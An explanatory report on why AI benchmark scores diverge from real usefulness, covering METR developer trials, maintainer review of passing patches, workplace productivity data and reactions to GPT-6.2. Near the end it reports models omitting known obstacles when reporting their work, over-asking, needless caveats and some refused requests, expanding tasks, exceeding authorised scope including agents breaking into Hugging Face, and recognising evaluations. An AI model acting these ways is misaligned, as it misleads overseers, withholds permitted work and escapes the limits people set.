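METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI now reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it reduces the total time by 25%. But if the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial will show no effect.

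Lower pay probably also discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

A survey doesn't need a comparison group working without AI, but respondents may again misjudge how much AI helps them. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in the 2025 trial.

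Another solution is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

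The pilot comes closer to testing whether a more capable model helps people more, but with only two models and one task, it cannot show how that help generally varies with benchmark scores. The goal was also to improve running time, which a program can measure, as in many benchmark tasks. The pilot may therefore favour models that developers trained on checkable problems.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

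In the first METR trial, developers' code had to meet their projects' standards as well as work. METR (2026), published in March, directly measured the difference between these two requirements. Four maintainers of software projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

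Maintainers disagree about what to accept, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged (added to the main code). They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average. Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

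The maintainers chose among three main reasons for a rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not properly solve the problem, even though it passed the tests.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch touched unrelated code and caused failures there.
- **Code quality:** the patch was wordy, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

The second reason often involves a lack of restraint, and the third can involve a lack of brevity. In the opening sales-report example, a maintainer would probably object to the new date library even though the report now includes the last day.

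Models with higher benchmark scores did not always produce more patches that maintainers would merge. Of the 95 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 and Claude 4 Opus on 60, but the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Many of Claude 4 Opus's patches worked but failed on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Claude 4 Opus and improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed 61, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of these two models.

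These comparisons relate benchmark scores to expert judgement, not to what users achieve. The maintainers' judgement is more demanding than a Chatbot Arena vote because they knew the projects and read the code. But they could not run the usual automatic checks, and the models could not revise their patches after feedback, as human developers normally can. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, so the result is not a fixed limit on what the models can do.

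### More code, but fewer gains in finished software

Workplace data can capture effects that a short trial misses, including the work that AI passes on to other people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review.

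The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of this increase could have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for company-wide changes using colleagues' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as use accumulated.

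That later gain is hard to interpret because developers who were already productive may use AI more. Two other statistical methods estimated average effects of about 14% and 18%, but neither was significant at the 5% level. Because the company gave staff unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, he and his colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound on what a typical company would gain.

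The extra pull requests doubled the amount of review work per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People wrote comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues can't rule out other harm to quality.

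The study could not connect the gains to better models. When the researchers tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases, because AI use was rising throughout the company anyway. The study also measured activity rather than the value of the finished software.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at later stages, closer to its users. They compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, interactive coding agents and agents that work alone.

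| Output per developer | Level after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step because people still have to review code, decide what to build and prepare releases. Demirer and colleagues model this with a formula in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, finished output is

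$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $A$ is the output of the AI-assisted stage and $H$ is the human effort after it, both starting at 1. The exponent −3 corresponds to their estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If human effort stays at 1, doubling $A$ raises finished output by 21%. Raising $A$ from 1 to 2.8 increases finished output by 24%, and even unlimited AI output would increase it by only 26%, so a better model can help much more by reducing the need for review than by writing code faster.

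Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. New apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from measures such as ratings and downloads, and the marketplaces leave out software that companies build for themselves.

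Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck across 718 firms. AI raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With AI agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more changes needed revision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviews of AI-written changes also took longer but did not involve more rounds of revision.

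These field studies compare people before and after they adopt AI. They don't measure how results vary with a model's benchmark score or with how much users like the model.

### From a patient's question to a decision

Patients have more trouble than programmers checking a model's answers, because they cannot test a diagnosis the way programmers can test code. They may also leave out a symptom that a doctor would ask about. Medical exam questions usually supply the relevant facts, and a model's score on them measures neither difficulty.

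Suppose a chatbot names the right condition 95% of the time when it has all the facts, and 40% of the time when the patient omits an important symptom. Patients mention the symptom in 80% of conversations. The chatbot lists several possible conditions, and when the right one is among them, the patient picks it 60% of the time. The share of patients who end up with the right answer is

$$(0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.40) \times 0.6 = 0.50$$

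These numbers are illustrative, and the programming trials cannot provide real ones for patients. But the example shows how a model could score 95% alone while only half of its users reach the right conclusion. The table shows the effect of different improvements.

| Improvement | Patients with the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The chatbot is always right when it has all the facts | 53% |
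| It always asks about the missing symptom | 57% |
| It explains its answer so clearly that 80% pick the right condition | 67% |

Preference data could teach a model to ask better questions or explain its answers more clearly, but it can also discourage the model from asking questions, as Meta's reward for heart reactions did. A patient using such a chatbot might never mention an important symptom, and a perfect exam score helps least in that case.

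## GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2: higher scores and complaints about working with the model

In the year to November 2026, OpenAI released several models that scored higher than their predecessors but were not always easier to work with. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The following month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the model's writing had become worse because the company had concentrated on reasoning and coding.

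Altman's explanation is about how OpenAI divided its effort. It doesn't imply that training a model to code makes it write worse, a problem that would be harder to fix. Alibaba's researchers suspected that kind of conflict between skills in Qwen3.

GPT-5.3 Instant, a later chat model, changed the tone of ChatGPT's answers and its use of caveats. OpenAI said benchmarks might not show these changes. A test that checks only the final answer gives the same score with or without three sentences of warnings before it, but the user has to read the warnings.

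### GPT-6.2: better results with fewer tokens

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, for difficult professional work, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. On GDPval v2, an internal test based on real projects in fields such as consulting and finance, Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than September's GPT-6 Astra and used 22% fewer output tokens. OpenAI cut the price of output tokens by 20%, so the output for such a task costs about 62% as much as before ($0.78 \times 0.80 \approx 0.62$).

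Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, also found higher scores at lower cost. The table shows results from its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, as reported in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Each model ran at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $4.00 |
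| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 57 | $6.24 |

OpenAI's most striking comparison is on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, where Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Fable ran at its maximum setting and Astra at a lower one called xhigh, which probably made the difference in cost look larger. Astra's score also covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that involved a fallback model. The exclusion probably doesn't explain Astra's lead, because Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on those nine tasks than on the others to close the gap.

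When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it published the model's highest score on each evaluation, whichever effort setting produced it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that a model developer can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions and that the results are better for marketing. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI recommends medium effort to developers building new applications, so their users may not get the performance measured at the highest settings.

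### What users liked and disliked

Altman acknowledged at the launch that OpenAI had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with" and promised to prioritise this in upcoming releases. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the statement in his newsletter, thezvi, collected users' reactions and found them mostly negative. He thinks Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants.

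Every, a 30-person media and software company, tested Astra on its own work before the release and reported that nobody on the team loved the model and nobody who tried it switched back to it. The testers found its writing much worse than before. Its designs started well but lacked variety, and it stopped too soon when asked to build a complete program.

Some people with hard technical problems were much happier with Astra. One user said it had finished a mathematics project that the user had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5, and another said it proved things that Opus could not. Opinions on its writing also differed, and one programmer thought Astra wrote much more clearly than the leading Claude models but had worse judgement.

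Several users preferred to have another AI model give Astra its tasks. One refused to use OpenAI's coding tool directly but found that it worked well when Claude assigned it jobs. In this arrangement, Astra solves well-defined problems and the other model talks with the user.

These reactions can't show what share of users were dissatisfied, because people choose whether to post them. If 70% of users are satisfied, but 5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users post a comment, about 63% of the comments will be negative. Every's team is a better sample than a collection of posts, since its members tried the model as part of their jobs, but they all work at one company. Early impressions can also go out of date. One user said that Astra initially refused some of his mathematical requests but became good after an update.

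On Artificial Analysis's AA-3D, people vote between 3D works that different models made from the same instructions, without knowing which model made each one. Mynavi News reports that Astra ranked first at launch, followed by Fable 5.2 and Sol. OpenAI's reputation couldn't have influenced these blind votes. But the voters judged only finished objects, and Every's main complaints concerned writing and long programming jobs, so Astra could win these votes and still be frustrating to work with.

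The scores and complaints show that capability and users' experience can diverge. Because OpenAI has not said how preference data shaped these models, it is unclear whether preference training, or a lack of it, caused the divergence.

### Shorter answers and missing facts

OpenAI has changed its models' default style more than once. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's prompting guides describe GPT-5.6 as generally more concise than GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra as tending to give detailed answers with lists and tables, and GPT-6.2 Astra as "more concise and direct by default than earlier models". OpenAI therefore advises developers switching to GPT-6.2 to reconsider instructions such as "be concise". An instruction that removed padding from GPT-6 Astra's answers might remove necessary information from GPT-6.2 Astra's.

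One benchmark result suggests that the shorter answers leave things out. GPT-6.2 Sol's score on SWE-Atlas-QnA fell by 14 points, reportedly because its answers omitted required facts. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* describes a test of 124 difficult questions about 11 large software projects, in which the model can run the software and read its code before answering. Experts listed the facts that each answer must contain, 12.3 on average. A language model checks for each fact, and an answer passes only if it contains all of them.

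In one example, a user asks why a load-testing program reports strange network timings. A good answer explains, among other things, that a connection time of zero means the program reused an existing connection, and that zeros on a Windows machine come from a limitation of the system's timer. An answer that omits only the Windows timer fails, just as a completely wrong one does.

Under this rule, a small chance of omitting each fact leads to a much larger chance of failing. If an answer needs 12 facts and includes each independently with probability $p$, it passes with probability $p^{12}$.

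| Chance of including each fact | Facts missing per answer | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.24 | 78% |
| 96% | 0.48 | 61% |
| 94% | 0.72 | 48% |
| 90% | 1.20 | 28% |

A fall from 96% to 94% lowers the pass rate by about 14 points, although the model leaves out only one more fact in every four answers. In practice, omissions probably cluster in certain answers, in which case a 14-point fall would require more missing facts. If Artificial Analysis scores the test the same way as Scale, Sol's result is evidence of more omissions, but it doesn't mean that 14% of the necessary information has disappeared.

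The test also doesn't show whether the shorter answers are better overall. It has no penalty for padding, so the safest strategy is to include everything that might be on the list. A user who only needed to know why the connection times were zero might prefer Sol's answer.

A model can use less effort without giving less complete answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra passed 62% of SWE-Atlas-QnA and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 54%. On a separate test of professional work, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

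GPT-6.2 Astra also did well on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark in which a model has to find facts in several documents and write something that meets every requirement of a detailed brief. OpenAI reports that Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. Scale, by contrast, deliberately leaves details out of its programming questions, as people often do at work. Shorter answers may do the most harm when the model has to decide what the user needs to know. However, the two results come from different GPT-6.2 models, so they don't test this explanation directly.

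A model can also omit problems when reporting on its own work. In the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI reports that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", as Mowshowitz quotes it. In the sales-report example, the model would fix the loop without mentioning the wrong totals in the invoices. The model has already identified the problem, so better reasoning alone would not help. Training for brevity might cause the omission, but so could a reward for appearing to finish the task.

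A user may not notice either kind of omission until later, so preference data collected right after an answer would probably miss many of these cases.

### When fewer words take more effort to read

An answer can also be short and complete but hard to read. OpenAI warns in its guide that after a long task, GPT-6.2 may use jargon, abbreviations or shorthand in its final answer that come from its own reasoning or from other agents. OpenAI suggests telling the model to write for someone who hasn't followed the work.

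Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for several features of English that earlier research had linked to slower or harder reading. The table gives examples from models in the study, with plainer alternatives.

| Feature | Model's wording | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
| Thing doing what a person or animal does | "this asymmetry bites" | this asymmetry causes a problem |
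| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | a generator of soundtracks for horror movies |
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | the job that you hate |

They also measured the distance between words that belong together, such as a subject and its verb, and how often the models used unusual word combinations. A text that uses many of these features is more likely to be hard to read, but none of them is an error, and a phrase such as "the job you hate" is easy to read.

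The researchers collected text from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, including GPT-5.6 and several Claude models. The study predates GPT-6.2. It covers three settings:

- **Chat:** 12 models each held ten conversations of up to 12 replies with a simulated user.
- **Coding:** the nine strongest models each looked for bugs in five software projects and discussed their fixes with a simulated owner.
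- **Essays:** all 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, 980 in total. The researchers compared these with 2,934 highly rated essays by American students.

In the other two settings, the human comparison was film subtitles for chat and Stack Exchange posts for coding. The nine strongest models all used more unusual word combinations than the human writing did, and more often paired things with verbs normally used for people or animals. Most also strung more nouns together and put related words further apart. The chat comparison is the weakest, because film dialogue rarely includes explanations of subjects such as savings accounts.

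To hold the meaning constant, Clark and colleagues used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. If "calendar it" comes back as "put it in your calendar", there was a plainer wording that the model didn't use. In chat and coding, most of the difficult features became less common after translation. Translation software tends to produce common phrasing, so some of the change would occur with any text. But text from the Llama models and the OLMo 3 base model changed much less, which suggests that this tendency doesn't explain the whole difference.

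Within the OLMo 3 family, the use of unusual word combinations relative to the translated text increased from the base model to the Instruct model to the Think model. Post-training therefore probably contributes to dense writing, but the comparison doesn't isolate preference training from the other stages. Newer models don't always write more densely. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 measures of difficulty, and eight of those differences were clearly larger than the margins of error.

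Clark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on checkable problems encourages compressed language, because it rewards a correct answer whether or not a person can follow it easily. Preference training has more often made answers longer. To test whether pressure to be brief could change a model's grammar, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most of the sentences had two correct versions, one slightly shorter, for example by leaving out "that". The reward included a length penalty similar to those Moonshot used for Kimi, and they varied its strength.

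Without a KL penalty, even the weakest length penalty made the model choose the shorter version more than 98% of the time in the two trained constructions with an optional "that". People keep or drop the word depending on the context.

With a KL penalty, the preference grew more gradually, as expected from the factor $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ in the business-plan example. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.04. If the model initially chooses each version half the time, a reward advantage of 0.02 raises the shorter version's share to 62%, and an advantage of 0.1 raises it to 92%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, even a tiny advantage brings the share close to 100%.

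The habit carried over to similar phrases that the model had not practised, such as "sure that" and "so that", but to only one of four less similar constructions, and only without the KL penalty. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a small model's grammar on a simple task. It doesn't establish that such penalties made frontier models hard to read, and OpenAI has not said whether it used one for GPT-6.2.

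The study also didn't test how people read these texts. A text full of these features might take longer to read, or people who use the models every day might get used to it. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) comes closer by comparing 496 human-written articles with language-model rewrites, but its reading times for those articles are a model's predictions. Finding out whether GPT-6.2's shorter answers save people time would require timing people as they read them and checking what they understood.

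### Asking too often, stopping early and doing too much

During a long task, a model has to decide when to ask the user a question. OpenAI says in its guide that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. Waiting is useful before a risky change but annoying when the answer is obvious, and it may explain some of the early stopping that Every's testers saw.

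Let $p$ be the chance that the model has understood the request, $L$ the time the user loses if it goes ahead wrongly, and $c$ the time a question costs. Asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

The table uses invented but plausible costs.

| Situation | Cost of a question | Cost of a mistake | Ask if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| User present, change easy to undo | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 90% |
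| User away for two hours, change easy to undo | 120 minutes | 10 minutes | Never |
| User away for two hours, a week's work at risk | 120 minutes | 2,400 minutes | 95% |

A model that asks the user whenever it is less than 90% sure works well when the user is there to answer. If the user is away, it can waste an afternoon waiting for a reply. For dangerous changes, the 90% threshold is too low, and the model goes ahead when it should ask. Training the model to ask less in every situation reduces needless interruptions, but it also reduces the questions that prevent serious damage.

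Even a low rate of needless interruptions can affect most long jobs. If the model has a 3% chance of stopping needlessly at each of 40 points in a programming job, it will interrupt about 70% of such jobs at least once. Someone who tests only short requests would hardly notice the problem.

OpenAI treats these situations differently in its guide's prompts. It instructs the model to make reasonable assumptions that it can reverse, state them and keep working. The model should stop if it is blocked, if the scope changes greatly or if the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. OpenAI also suggests that developers add a tool that lets the model ask a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Questions then delay the work much less when the user is away.

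A benchmark can reward a habit that annoys users. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of GDPx, which includes healthcare and insurance tasks, compared with 9.3% for Fable 5.2, the previous best. Much of the gain came from tasks on which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Asking is appropriate when a task involves someone's medical records, but a person building a website may not want to approve every step.

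Users also complained that Astra did too much. Mowshowitz says it tends to expand its task, and suspects that it aims for what an AI grader would rate highly. One user advised having another AI watch Astra to keep it on task. OpenAI's guide includes an editing instruction to "preserve the author's content and wording", which addresses a milder form of the same problem.

A model can also do too much by going beyond what the user has authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then used the incident as the basis for a test of whether a model stays within its limits when its task is difficult or impossible. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards had exceeded its limits in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

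Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is why OpenAI compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol.

The extra pauses in GPT-6.2 Astra could be a side effect of training it to respect such limits. The order of events fits this explanation, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. The model may also show more restraint in tests than in ordinary work. According to the system card, it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated.
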